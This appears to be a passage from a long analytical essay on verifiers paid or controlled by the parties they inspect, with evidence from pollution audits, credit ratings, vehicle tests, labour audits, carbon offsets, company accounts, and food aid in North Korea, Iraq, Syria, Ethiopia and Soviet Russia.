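The blogger gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors whom polluters choose and pay. He called the old system a straw man and wrote that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works, such as school buildings. Duflo and colleagues, however, knew of no market in which someone other than the inspected party hired the auditor. The direction of the result was easy to predict, but its size and the plants' response were harder to guess. The blogger accepted that credible numbers could help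 reformers overcome resistance inside the regulator.

### Whether the reform lasted

The board's leaders approved a reform based on the study in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent. 3ie dates the change to 23 January 2015. Since March 2015, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials can choose who audits each plant. Plants pay a fixed amount for the audit.

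The approved reform included backchecks. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the press release announcing the reform, promised that somebody would double-check auditors' work. By 2019 the on-site checks had not begun, and officials read through the audit reports themselves instead. A former official told 3ie that "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable were taken up" and that the board had put off the others. None of the officials explained the delay, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have caused it. 3ie's list of approved changes does not include the accuracy bonus.

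Gujarat therefore adopted only part of the package the experiment tested. Random assignment makes it harder for a plant to reward an auditor with future work. But without a second measurement, an auditor can still save money by inventing readings, and a plant can still offer a bribe after learning which auditor it has.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found that auditors' air readings did not match data from the board's inspections or from continuous monitors. Only six of the reports estimated the plant's total emissions, and five of those contained errors. The public could not read any of the reports. CAG concluded that the missing information "defeated" the scheme's purpose.

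This is poor evidence on whether the experiment's effect lasted. CAG does not say whether the auditors' readings were too low or too high. Its sample also included refineries and power stations, while the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants. Repeating the original backchecks would be a much better test.

Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of the Gujarat system, but neither had adopted one by 2019, and plants there continued to certify their own compliance. Neither state had an established group of auditors to assign or a court order requiring audits.

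In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules require random assignment and bar auditors from having a financial interest in the plants they audit, but leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. They also list audits that the owner of a project assigns, which seems to conflict with random assignment. Auditors have a right to enter the site and take samples only when a government body has assigned the audit.

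Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) connects the rules to the Gujarat experiment and notes that the rules do not address the conflict of interest that payment can create. A former chairman of Bihar's pollution board points out in the article that someone still has to act on the violations auditors report. Almost half of the posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant.

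Some of the Gujarat researchers have since run trials that rely less on auditors. In Surat, they worked with 344 factories that already had devices sending live readings of particulate emissions to the regulator, and randomly placed half in a market for pollution permits. J-PAL reports that the factories in the market cut emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the rest. Both groups had the devices, so this result measures the effect of the permit market and does not show whether live monitoring is more reliable than an auditor's visit. In Maharashtra, the same researchers are studying public star ratings based on government tests. Early results suggest that the regulator is more likely to send a legal notice to a plant with a public rating.

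### From measurements to judgements

In Gujarat, auditors' reports became much more accurate when their incentives changed. This may seem to conflict with the laboratory experiments on the motorcycle collision, in which paying people for accurate predictions did not measurably reduce their bias. Duflo and colleagues present their trial partly as a test of the related claim that auditors deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial.

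The two findings are compatible because the tasks differed. The laboratory participants had to make a judgement, whereas the Gujarat auditors had to report a number from a standard test, which many had probably not run. Financial incentives can lead someone to take a measurement or to stop inventing one, even if they do little about sincere bias.

The Gujarat trial is most informative about checks that depend on routine measurement. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors or to environmental regulation in other countries. Financial auditors, they note, need time to learn a client's books, so assignments longer than a year might work better for them. They also warn that the effect could weaken over time if backcheckers began to collude with auditors.

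The same experiment would also be harder to run on an audit that depends on judgement. In Gujarat, a college could check the auditor's reading by sampling the same chimney ten days later. If two auditors disagree about whether a company's safety procedures are adequate, no instrument can show which is right. A trial could randomly assign auditors and find that they became stricter, but it would need other evidence, such as later accidents or faults planted by the researchers, to show that they became more accurate.

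## Records from markets in which the inspected party pays

Trials like the one in Gujarat are rare, so most evidence about client-paid verifiers comes from market records. Because clients and verifiers choose each other, these records show associations more readily than causes. For example, a cautious accounting firm may turn away risky clients, so its good record may partly reflect the clients it kept. Researchers can adjust for a car's age or a company's size, but not for what only the client and the verifier know.

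Most of the records also lack a backcheck, so they can show that one group of verifiers was stricter than another but not which group was right. The more convincing studies use a change that affected only some verifiers, or a later event, such as a default, that shows a pass was mistaken.

### Credit ratings

American rating agencies once charged investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain S&P's increase,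 because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars. The rise occurred only among bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests a conflict of interest rather than better information from paying issuers. The comparison does not show that the new ratings were less accurate, because S&P could have been too harsh before 1974.

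Studies disagree about whether issuer-paid credit ratings are less accurate than investor-paid ones. In *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by subscribers. They found that Moody's was slower to identify companies at risk of default, even after allowing for its reluctance to change ratings often, and that it ranked companies by risk less accurately. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared three issuer-paid agencies with the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones and found that neither way of paying had a general advantage. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, which issuers also pay, was more lenient and no more accurate. Agencies differ in their methods and staff as well as in who pays them, so comparing a handful of agencies can't isolate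 the effect of payment.

Investors can also want a particular rating, high if they own the bond and low if they have bet against it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings favoured the paying client's position. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice a slanted rating.

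A long relationship with a rating agency also appears to affect ratings. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with an agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. If the agency had learned that these companies were safer, the companies should have defaulted less. Bond buyers seem to have noticed, because they demanded a discount on these companies' bonds.

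Issuer-paid S&P may have done well in Qin and Zhou's comparison partly because defaults are public, so investors can check an agency's old ratings against them. Regulation may also have helped. Investor-paid agencies used to change their ratings ahead of issuer-paid ones, but Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2019), in *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, found that this lead weakened after American reforms between 2002 and 2006. The issuer-paid agencies had also faced public criticism over Enron at about that time, which may explain part of the change.

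These protections did not prevent inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities, which are investments that pay holders from the repayments on many home loans. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over their part in the financial crisis. Defaults exposed the bad ratings only after investors had bought the securities. This fits Bolton and colleagues' prediction that ratings are inflated more in booms.

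### Vehicle emissions tests

Bolton and colleagues also predicted that competition could make client-paid verifiers worse. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues tested this in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), using 28 million emissions tests that 11,423 licensed stations in New York State carried out from 2007 to 2010. The state set the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. Most also repaired cars, and a driver might spend over $2,200 a year on servicing and repairs for a 2006 Jeep, which made future business worth far more than the test fee. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year.

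About 93% of cars passed inspection. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or about 70 fewer failures per 100,000 cars. The first competitor had about three times that effect. The result held after Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

Stations close to each other might also have higher pass rates because mechanics learn from their neighbours. To test this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that police departments, universities, utilities and similar bodies ran for their own vehicles. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when other stations were nearby.

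A difference in the test rules for older and newer cars provided stronger evidence of cheating. An inspector plugs a reader into the car's computer, which stores fault codes. A mechanic can erase the codes, but doing so also resets several "readiness indicators", which return only after substantial driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of these indicators missing, while newer cars could have only one missing, so erasing codes worked better on the older cars. Competition raised pass rates among the older cars and had little effect on the newer ones. Honest repairs or better-maintained cars in busy areas would be unlikely to produce a difference that began exactly where the rule changed.

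Stations in their first year responded more strongly to nearby competitors than established ones did. Nearly three-quarters of new stations closed within two years, so they badly needed customers. Competition had no detectable effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. These patterns fit *auditor shopping*, although customers did not need to ask for a false pass, because a station could learn that strict testing drove people away.

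In 2010, New York officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of inspection stations, or about one for every thousand tests. They revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition still affected pass rates, which suggests that some stations considered the risk acceptable.

Bennett and colleagues had no second test of each car, so they could not count false passes. Their estimate covers only the extra leniency linked to nearby competitors, and a station with no competitors nearby could also be lenient. They cite earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York that estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed.

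### Factory labour audits

In vehicle testing, the customer both pays for the test and picks the station. Factory audits partly separate paying from choosing. Clothing, toy and electronics brands set labour standards for the factories that supply them and send auditors to check. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all done by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and whether the factory or the brand would pay.

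Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between good and bad factories did not affect the comparison. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, a fall from the average of 6.5 per audit to 5.9.

This gap is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, probably because factories often paid for audits without choosing the auditor, so they had less power to reward a lenient auditor with more work. But payment might not cause the gap at all, since brands that pay for audits may care more about labour conditions and ask for stricter checks. Short and colleagues adjusted for the country where each brand had its headquarters, but that does not account for differences between brands from the same country.

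Audit teams also reported 4% fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before. The company assigned auditors mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably did not send returning auditors to factories it expected to have fewer violations. Short and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier audits, since factories fix some problems between visits. Returning auditors could report fewer violations because they are friendlier towards managers, or because they look again for the same faults and miss new ones.

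Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each additional in-house course their most highly trained member had taken, but graduate degrees made no measurable difference. Teams with at least one woman also reported more violations than all-male teams, perhaps because many factory workers are women and speak more openly to female auditors. Some of the variation between reports is therefore unrelated to who pays.

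An inexperienced auditor may list trivial faults, so a higher count is not always more accurate. Short and colleagues had no backchecks to test whether the higher counts were more accurate. Serious failures sometimes become public only through a disaster. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers in a Pakistani factory with locked exits and barred windows, weeks after auditors had certified it under a respected labour standard that forbade both.

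In another paper on supplier audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when auditors were highly trained and the programme took a cooperative approach. Cooperation may therefore help factories improve, even though familiarity between auditors and managers may make reports less strict.

### Carbon offsets

A carbon offset project earns credits for cutting emissions below what they would have been without it. A developer might protect a forest or distribute efficient stoves, then sell the credits to companies that want to compensate for their own emissions. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) reports that developers hire auditors at each stage, from planning to monitoring. The auditors need approval from a registry such as Verra, which issues the credits.

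Auditors of carbon offset projects can count stoves, but nobody can observe how much forest people would have cut down without the project. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, write that more than 80% of credits might not represent real reductions. They examined 95 Verra projects already known to have received too many credits. Of the 33 auditors approved by Verra, 21 had taken part in 305 audits of these projects, an average of about three per project, according to their replies to critics, which REDD-Monitor reposted in *Caveat emptor*.

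This suggests that the failures were not confined to a few rogue firms, but it can't show that payment caused them. Giles and Coglianese deliberately chose bad projects and did not compare them with projects whose auditors were paid by someone else. Busy auditors would probably appear in such a sample even if they rarely made mistakes. Giles and Coglianese accept that the sample is not representative and base their argument about payment on research in other markets.

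Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* replies that the 95 projects are less than 4% of Verra's projects, and that four auditors made most of the faulty approvals. But 4% is not an estimate of the failure rate, because nobody has examined the remaining projects with the same care. The 80% figure would overstate that rate if researchers tended to study projects that already looked suspicious. A random sample of projects, reassessed by people the developers did not choose, would be more informative than either figure.

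Verra also blames some of the failures on fraud by developers. US authorities have charged the former head of C-Quest Capital, which ran stove projects, with crimes linked to excess credits. If the developer kept false records, that is a fair defence of the auditors, but it also means their approval gave buyers little protection.

Verra defends having clients pay for their own audits, asking "Who else would?" and pointing out that they do so in many industries. It argues that oversight matters more than who pays. Its staff review every audit, it introduced scorecards for auditors in 2024, and it suspended four auditors over 37 rice projects. However, Giles and Coglianese note that Verra's own fees depend on the number of credits, so it loses revenue when it makes auditors stricter. Transparency International U.S.'s *Offsetting Accountability in the VCM* (2025) adds that some developers wrote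 the methods used to calculate their own projects' credits.

New rules have not removed the conflict of interest. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that a crediting system under the Paris Agreement requires auditors to assess threats to their own impartiality but still lets developers hire and pay them. California's greenhouse gas programme does more to limit long relationships between verifiers and regulated companies, which must change verifiers every six years, according to Short and colleagues.

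### Company accounts after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing both kinds of income if it challenged the accounts.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left companies paying their auditors but barred audit firms from selling those companies many consulting services, such as designing financial computer systems. It gave the power to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor to a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers who prepare the accounts. The profession had mostly reviewed itself until the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones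 at least every three years.

Research on consulting fees supported the ban less than the Enron case might suggest. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress. An auditor who doubts that a company can survive must say so in a "going-concern" warning, which managers dislike. Auditors that earned more from consulting were not significantly less likely to give one. DeFond and colleagues suggest that the threat of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

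Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. Paying auditors higher fees for computer systems or internal auditing, both of which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted, was not associated with significantly more corrections. Higher fees for tax advice were associated with fewer, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the company. The researchers found some association between corrections and fees for unspecified services.

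Neither study shows that payment by the client is harmless. Every company studied paid its auditor for the audit itself, so the researchers could test only the effect of extra fees. Corrections are also an imperfect measure, because undiscovered misstatements are never corrected.

The evidence on long relationships between auditors and clients differs from the evidence on factories and ratings. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client, and found no increase after many years. New auditors may miss more while they learn the company's books. Companies planning fraud might also change auditors first, which would produce the same pattern. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the lead partner to rotate but not the firm, so the firm keeps some of its knowledge of the client.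 In 2011 the PCAOB considered requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but it did not adopt the requirement.

There is better evidence for public inspection of auditors. Some foreign governments stopped the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), from inspecting local auditors of US-listed companies. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared these auditors with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, differences that were not present before inspections began. Both groups were paid by their clients. However, the countries that blocked inspections may have differed in other ways from those that allowed them.

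### Differences between the markets

Being paid by the inspected party affects verifiers differently in different markets. The effect may depend on whether their mistakes come to light, whether anyone checks their work, and how easily a dissatisfied client can switch to another verifier.

| Market | Can a false pass be discovered later? | Does anyone check the verifier? | Can the client leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
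| Credit ratings | Often, if the issuer defaults | Investors compare agencies, and regulators oversee them | Yes, though large investors may expect a rating from a particular agency |
| Vehicle tests | Rarely, unless someone tests the car again | The state audits stations | Easily |
| Factory audits | Sometimes, after an accident or a worker's complaint | The brand can send another team | Seldom, because the brand usually arranges the audit |
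| Carbon offsets | With difficulty, because the comparison is hypothetical | The registry, which earns more when it issues more credits | Yes, by hiring another approved auditor |
| Company accounts | Often, after a correction or bankruptcy | The PCAOB inspects audit firms | Yes, but directors decide and the company must disclose the change |

The studies that found no measurable harm from client payment or consulting fees covered bond ratings and audits of company accounts. In both markets, an undeserved pass can cost investors money, so they have a reason to trace the mistake and sometimes to sue. In vehicle testing, by contrast, a driver can go to another garage, and nobody notices if one more polluting car passes.

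Later discovery of a faulty assessment protects people only if it comes soon enough. Mortgage defaults exposed inflated credit ratings after the losses had spread, and the Brumadinho mining dam in Brazil collapsed after an outside firm had certified it as stable.

Five markets are too few to show which protection matters most, especially because they also differ in how much judgement a verifier must use. A comparison within one market is more informative than one across markets if only one condition changes. The closest examples are Lamoreaux's study, for checks on the verifier, and the New York stations, for the client's freedom to leave.

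## Aid delivered through the government being monitored

A government that receives food aid usually has considerable power over the people who check on it, because it issues their visas, controls the roads and often runs the warehouses. The government's *delivery claim* is that the food reached hungry people. Those people could confirm or deny this, but they may be afraid to talk to a foreigner in front of an official.

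*Diversion* means that aid, or the money for it, ends up with someone the donor did not intend to help. Most well-documented cases are failures, because inquiries follow scandals and the best records often become available only when a government falls or a war ends.

### North Korea from 1995

North Korea appealed for international food aid in 1995, after floods worsened an existing famine. Haggard and Noland (2007), in *Famine in North Korea*, estimate that the famine killed between 600,000 and 1 million people, or 3% to 5% of the population. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) promised donors that their grain would go to those most at risk, such as young children and pregnant women. The grain passed through state warehouses to state nurseries, schools, hospitals and ration centres, which handed it out.

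*Hunger and Human Rights* (Haggard and Noland, 2005) describes the government's restrictions on monitors. They had to request visits in advance and could not drop in on a school at random. The government kept Korean speakers off WFP's foreign staff and supplied the interpreters itself. It also closed about 40 of roughly 200 counties to monitors. WFP refused to send food to the closed counties, which protected the food from diversion but meant that people there received none of it.

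Nobody has a reliable figure for how much food aid to North Korea was diverted. Haggard and Noland thought as much as 30% was plausible, and other estimates ranged widely. The evidence came mainly from refugees and from sightings of donated grain in markets. Refugees had often fled hunger in the poor north-east, so they were more likely than other North Koreans to have gone without aid. WFP sacks in a market could point to theft by officials, but families also sold their rations and traders reused the sacks.

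Haggard and Noland found firmer evidence on a related question in trade figures, which show that North Korea bought less food abroad as aid arrived. Even if every donated sack had reached a child, the aid would have freed some of the government's foreign currency for other uses, which monitors cannot detect by following sacks.

Feffer (2006), in *North Korea and the International Politics of Famine*, writes that Médecins Sans Frontières and CARE withdrew, complaining that the government restricted their operations. There were also allegations that officials distributed food according to people's political classification and had abandoned parts of the country. The US government later cut its contributions to WFP, partly because monitoring was weak.

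WFP had more to lose by leaving, since it fed more than a third of the population, according to *North Korea and the International Politics of Famine*. WFP's defenders argued that the army had first claim on the domestic harvest and little need to steal imported maize. They also pointed to surveys in which the share of stunted children fell from 62% in 1998 to 37% in 2004. The fall is some evidence against the idea that almost no aid reached children, but it can't show how much did, because the government helped run the surveys, the first covered fewer areas, and harvests had improved in the meantime.

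A later American programme, which began in 2008, obtained better terms for monitoring. One of its monitors wrote in the Los Angeles Times (*Should we feed North Korea?*, 2011) that it was the first to allow Korean-speaking monitors, who visited homes, schools and orphanages far from the capital. The monitor argues that this thorough monitoring made large-scale diversion difficult, and that the elite did not want the corn-soy blend the programme supplied. This is a participant's account, but it describes checks that WFP's staff could not make. North Korea ended the programme early, in March 2009.

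The government had also exercised its power to end a WFP programme. In September 2005 a deputy foreign minister asked the UN to stop WFP's emergency aid by the end of the year, according to *A Matter of Survival*, a Human Rights Watch report. *The economy*, a book chapter on North Korea, says the government also demanded an "extraordinary reduction" in monitoring, and the United States cancelled a grain shipment in response. WFP returned in 2006 with a much smaller programme and far fewer staff.

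### Iraq's Oil-for-Food Programme, 1996 to 2003

The UN imposed sanctions on Iraq after the country invaded Kuwait in 1990. Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, Iraq could sell oil again if the money went into a UN-controlled account and was spent on food, medicine and other civilian goods. Saddam Hussein's government kept the right to choose who bought the oil and who supplied the goods. UN officials and a committee of the Security Council reviewed the contracts. The government distributed the goods in the centre and south, and UN agencies distributed them in the three Kurdish governorates of the north.

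Because the Iraqi government chose the suppliers, it could take kickbacks from them. Suppose a company sold Iraq $1 million worth of wheat. It would write a contract for $1.1 million, collect that sum from the UN account and secretly return $100,000 to the government. The wheat could arrive in full, and a border inspector who compared the cargo with the contract would find nothing wrong, because only the price was false.

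Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, led the inquiry that exposed these payments. More than 2,000 companies were involved in kickbacks and bribes that brought the government nearly $2 billion, according to a United Nations press release on the inquiry's final report. By most accounts, the monthly food ration still reached households across the country. So the claim that food was delivered was largely true, but suppliers often claimed falsely that they had followed the programme's rules.

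The inquiry had unusually good evidence. MEMRI (2005), a research institute that follows Middle Eastern media, reports that the inquiry's staff conducted more than 1,100 interviews and collected over 12 million pages of documents, including extensive Iraqi government records. Outsiders could hardly have obtained those records before the 2003 invasion removed Saddam.

The UN hired the inspection companies, so Iraq did not control their appointment. Saybolt measured the oil exports. Lloyd's Register and later Cotecna confirmed that goods had arrived, but judging the prices was not part of their job. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) also describes how a Saybolt inspector took bribes to let a tanker, the Essex, load more oil than its papers showed.

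Cotecna raised a different concern because it had employed the son of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) devotes a separate part to how the company won its contract. The inquiry did not find enough evidence that the Secretary-General had influenced the choice, but criticised him for not properly investigating the conflict of interest. The UN, which supervised the programme, also covered its running costs with 2.2% of the oil revenue, which gave it a financial interest in keeping the programme going.

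Most of Saddam's illicit income came from outside the programme. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a CIA investigation's estimates of $1.7 billion from kickbacks and surcharges and $10.9 billion from oil smuggling. Better inspection of the programme's own cargoes would have done nothing about the smuggling, some of which Security Council members knew about and tolerated.

In Iraq under sanctions, UN agencies distributed aid in the north and the government distributed it in the centre and south. A UNICEF survey published in 1999 seemed to show that the UN agencies did this better, but Iraqi government staff had carried out the survey in the centre and south. It found that child mortality had more than doubled there while falling in the north. Surveys after 2003 found no such rise, and Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions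 in Iraq*, concluded that the government had manipulated the data.

The comparison is harder still because the north also received more money per person, had better-watered farmland and traded more freely across its borders. Kickbacks still affected the north despite UN distribution, because Baghdad bought food and medicine in bulk for the whole country. But UN agencies bought other goods for the north themselves, so the government got no cut of those contracts.

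### Syria under Assad

During Syria's civil war, UN agencies promised to help people according to need, but in government-held areas Bashar al-Assad's officials decided who could deliver the help. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Humanitarian Aid Corruption in Regime-Held Syria* (2022), foreign donors had to work through either the Syrian Arab Red Crescent or the Syria Trust for Development, which Assad's wife founded and ran. The government also chose the local staff that international organisations in Damascus had to hire.

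WFP spent $866 million in Syria in the 18 months from January 2022. An internal audit by WFP (2024) found that only its local partners could see the names and identity details of the people it fed in that period. The partners surveyed families' needs and sent WFP anonymous records, and WFP verified 1% of them. Some partners refused access to distribution sites and the related reports. WFP would have struggled to catch a partner that invented a hundred families, because it could count the rations it sent but not match them to people. The audit also covered areas outside Assad's control, so his government was not to blame for every restriction.

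The government could profit from aid even when food reached the right people. Agencies had to buy Syrian pounds at an official exchange rate. In March 2021, $100 was worth about 470,000 pounds on the black market, but an aid agency received only 150,000 for it, about a third as much.

CSIS's *How the Assad Regime Systematically Diverts Tens of Millions in Aid*, a 2021 commentary from a Washington think tank, uses 779 entries in the UN's procurement database to estimate the losses. UN agencies spent at least $113 million in Syrian pounds in 2020, and about $60 million of that was lost in the currency exchange. The combined loss for 2019 and 2020 was about $100 million. These figures exclude salaries, cash aid, charities' spending and $75 million in contracts with suppliers whose names the UN withheld.

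The estimate is better evidence of what recipients lost than of what the government gained. Private banks had to sell only half of their hard currency to the central bank, and the black-market rate might have moved if aid agencies had exchanged all their dollars on the black market. The loss also depended on bargaining. After the UN reportedly negotiated a better rate, the gap between its rate and the black-market rate narrowed to 32% by September 2021.

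Files that emerged after Assad fell on 8 December 2024 support the claim that the government profited from the exchange rate. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reviewed a memo in which his foreign minister explained that UN payments to private security firms passed through the central bank. The bank converted the dollars at the official rate, and the state kept the difference.

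Other files concern Shorouk, a security firm that received at least $11 million from the UN. In a leaked 2021 letter, its general manager called it "the only company owned and controlled by the General Intelligence Directorate", one of Assad's intelligence services. He has since told ICIJ that the directorate never owned the firm and that he paid the directorate protection money. The foreign minister wrote that such firms safeguarded against "suspicious activities" by UN employees. The UN's country team says it has found no incident of guards monitoring its staff.

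The UN had some warning about Shorouk, because in 2022 Human Rights Watch and another organisation had raised the firm's reported links to the regime. The country team told ICIJ that its checks had found no verifiable evidence that the intelligence services owned the firm. It added that the government had revoked several competitors' licences during the 2022 bidding, which left the UN to choose between two companies that met its standards.

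A second audit, by WFP (2025), found that WFP could for the first time see the names and personal details of everyone it assisted in Syria. The audit period began in January 2024, so this change may have started before Assad fell. The new data showed that about 19% of enrolled households had no record of collecting food, a problem that anonymous data would probably have hidden. Deleted distribution lists and access problems might explain some of these cases, but the auditors also saw a possible weakness in checks that the households existed.

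WFP's pool of suppliers in Syria grew from about 40 to more than 300 after Assad's fall, according to ICIJ's *Companies once tied to Assad kept winning UN contracts* (2026). Even so, at least 11 companies once linked to his regime received about $10 million from the UN in 2025. *When reform forgets* (Islam and Sciolto, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the new government revived an Assad-era rule requiring international charities to register through one of two intermediary bodies that earlier reports had linked to diversion.

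### Ethiopia in 2023

War in Ethiopia's northern Tigray region and a severe drought left millions of people hungry. In September 2021, USAID, then the US government's aid agency, told the National Security Council that it would take a "no regrets" approach to preventing famine, expanding aid even where it could not monitor it adequately. Its food went mainly through the World Food Programme (WFP) and a group of charities led by Catholic Relief Services (CRS). WFP did not control who received its food or who handed it out, according to a later WFP audit.

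The USAID Office of Inspector General's *Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025) describes how little USAID checked. Three officials oversaw 15 food awards worth more than $1.4 billion, along with other work, and one of them was responsible for nearly $1 billion. They and their colleagues relied mainly on video meetings with WFP and CRS every two weeks. A senior official said staff had "low trust" in the two organisations' data, but staff did little to verify it. USAID had not hired an outside monitor, partly because hiring one could take more than two years.

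A ceasefire in November 2022 made travel safer, and USAID resumed regular visits to Tigray in February 2023. During a trip the next month, its staff found widespread diversion. On further visits they found it in 6 of the country's 11 regions and one of its two self-governing cities. Some of the food had gone on sale in local markets. Monitors in the field found the diversion within weeks, after many months of video meetings had failed to reveal it.

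The inspector general concludes that a more thorough approach would probably have revealed the diversion sooner, which is plausible but can't be tested. Poor phone and internet connections in Tigray ruled out virtual site visits, and an outside monitor might not have been able to travel safely during the war. USAID could more easily have compared the organisations' reports with other sources, but it did not.

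Addis Standard, an Ethiopian news outlet, obtained a donors' memo which said that federal and regional government bodies appeared to have organised the scheme and that military units had benefited. The US government did not publicly name any individuals. WFP's investigators examined three regions and found no evidence that its staff or partners had taken part in large-scale diversion before distribution. WFP was investigating itself, and its finding does not cover what happened to the food after distribution.

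Reuters' *UN food agency failed to act as U.S. aid was looted* reports a more troubling explanation for WFP's silence. Its sources said WFP ignored signs of theft because it feared the government would retaliate by letting fewer aid trucks into Tigray. An official at Ethiopia's relief agency denied that the government would have done so. If the sources are right, fear of losing access deterred WFP from acting on the theft, much as fear of losing future contracts can deter a commercial auditor from reporting a client's violations.

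USAID stopped its food aid to Tigray on 3 May 2023 and to the rest of Ethiopia on 7 June. It resumed aid to about a million refugees in October, after the government agreed to stop dispatching, storing and distributing their food, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. resumes food aid deliveries to Ethiopia after halt over 'widespread' theft* (2023). USAID resumed nationwide aid on 14 November for a one-year trial. PBS's *U.S. will resume food aid to millions in Ethiopia after monthslong pause* describes many of the new terms.

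| | Before the pause | Terms for resuming aid |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of recipients | WFP did not control who was chosen | Aid organisations and officials approve the lists jointly |
| Storage and distribution | The government ran both in some regions and programmes | WFP and CRS take over |
| Transport and stocks | USAID relied on its partners' reports | GPS tracking of trucks and spot checks of warehouses and mills |
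| Monitoring | Mostly video meetings | Field visits and an outside monitor |

These terms gave the aid organisations more custody of the food, but the government kept more influence than USAID had wanted. The agency had first tried to remove officials from the process altogether. The changes alone do not show that less food went missing, and USAID had no reliable figure for losses before the pause to compare with later losses.

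### The American Relief Administration in Soviet Russia, 1921

The new terms in Ethiopia resemble those that the American Relief Administration (ARA), a charity led by Herbert Hoover, obtained in Soviet Russia a century earlier. In the summer of 1921, Soviet Russia faced a famine that would kill millions, and the ARA offered to feed children and the sick. The ARA would not hand its food to a government it distrusted, and the Soviets suspected its staff would be spies.

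The two sides signed an agreement in Riga on 20 August. The ARA could choose its own staff, move them freely around the country on relief business and set up local committees to distribute food. The food remained the ARA's property until it was eaten. The Soviet government would pay for transport and storage and could have representatives on the committees. In return, the ARA promised to stay out of politics and to feed people regardless of race, religion or social status.

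The Soviets kept more control under a separate agreement that the explorer Fridtjof Nansen signed a week later for European relief organisations. It put distribution under a committee shared with a Soviet representative. Hoover had far more food to offer than Nansen and could credibly threaten to withhold it.

The terms held only in part. Bertrand Patenaude's *The Big Show in Bololand* (2002) describes how the secret police arrested some of the ARA's Russian employees and how a security official assigned to the ARA tried to supervise its work. In early 1922 the railways failed to move the ARA's corn, and local authorities seized some of it. The ARA's director in Russia, William Haskell, then sent Hoover an uncoded telegram, so that Soviet officials could read it, and recommended halting shipments. Senior officials intervened, and the trains began to move.

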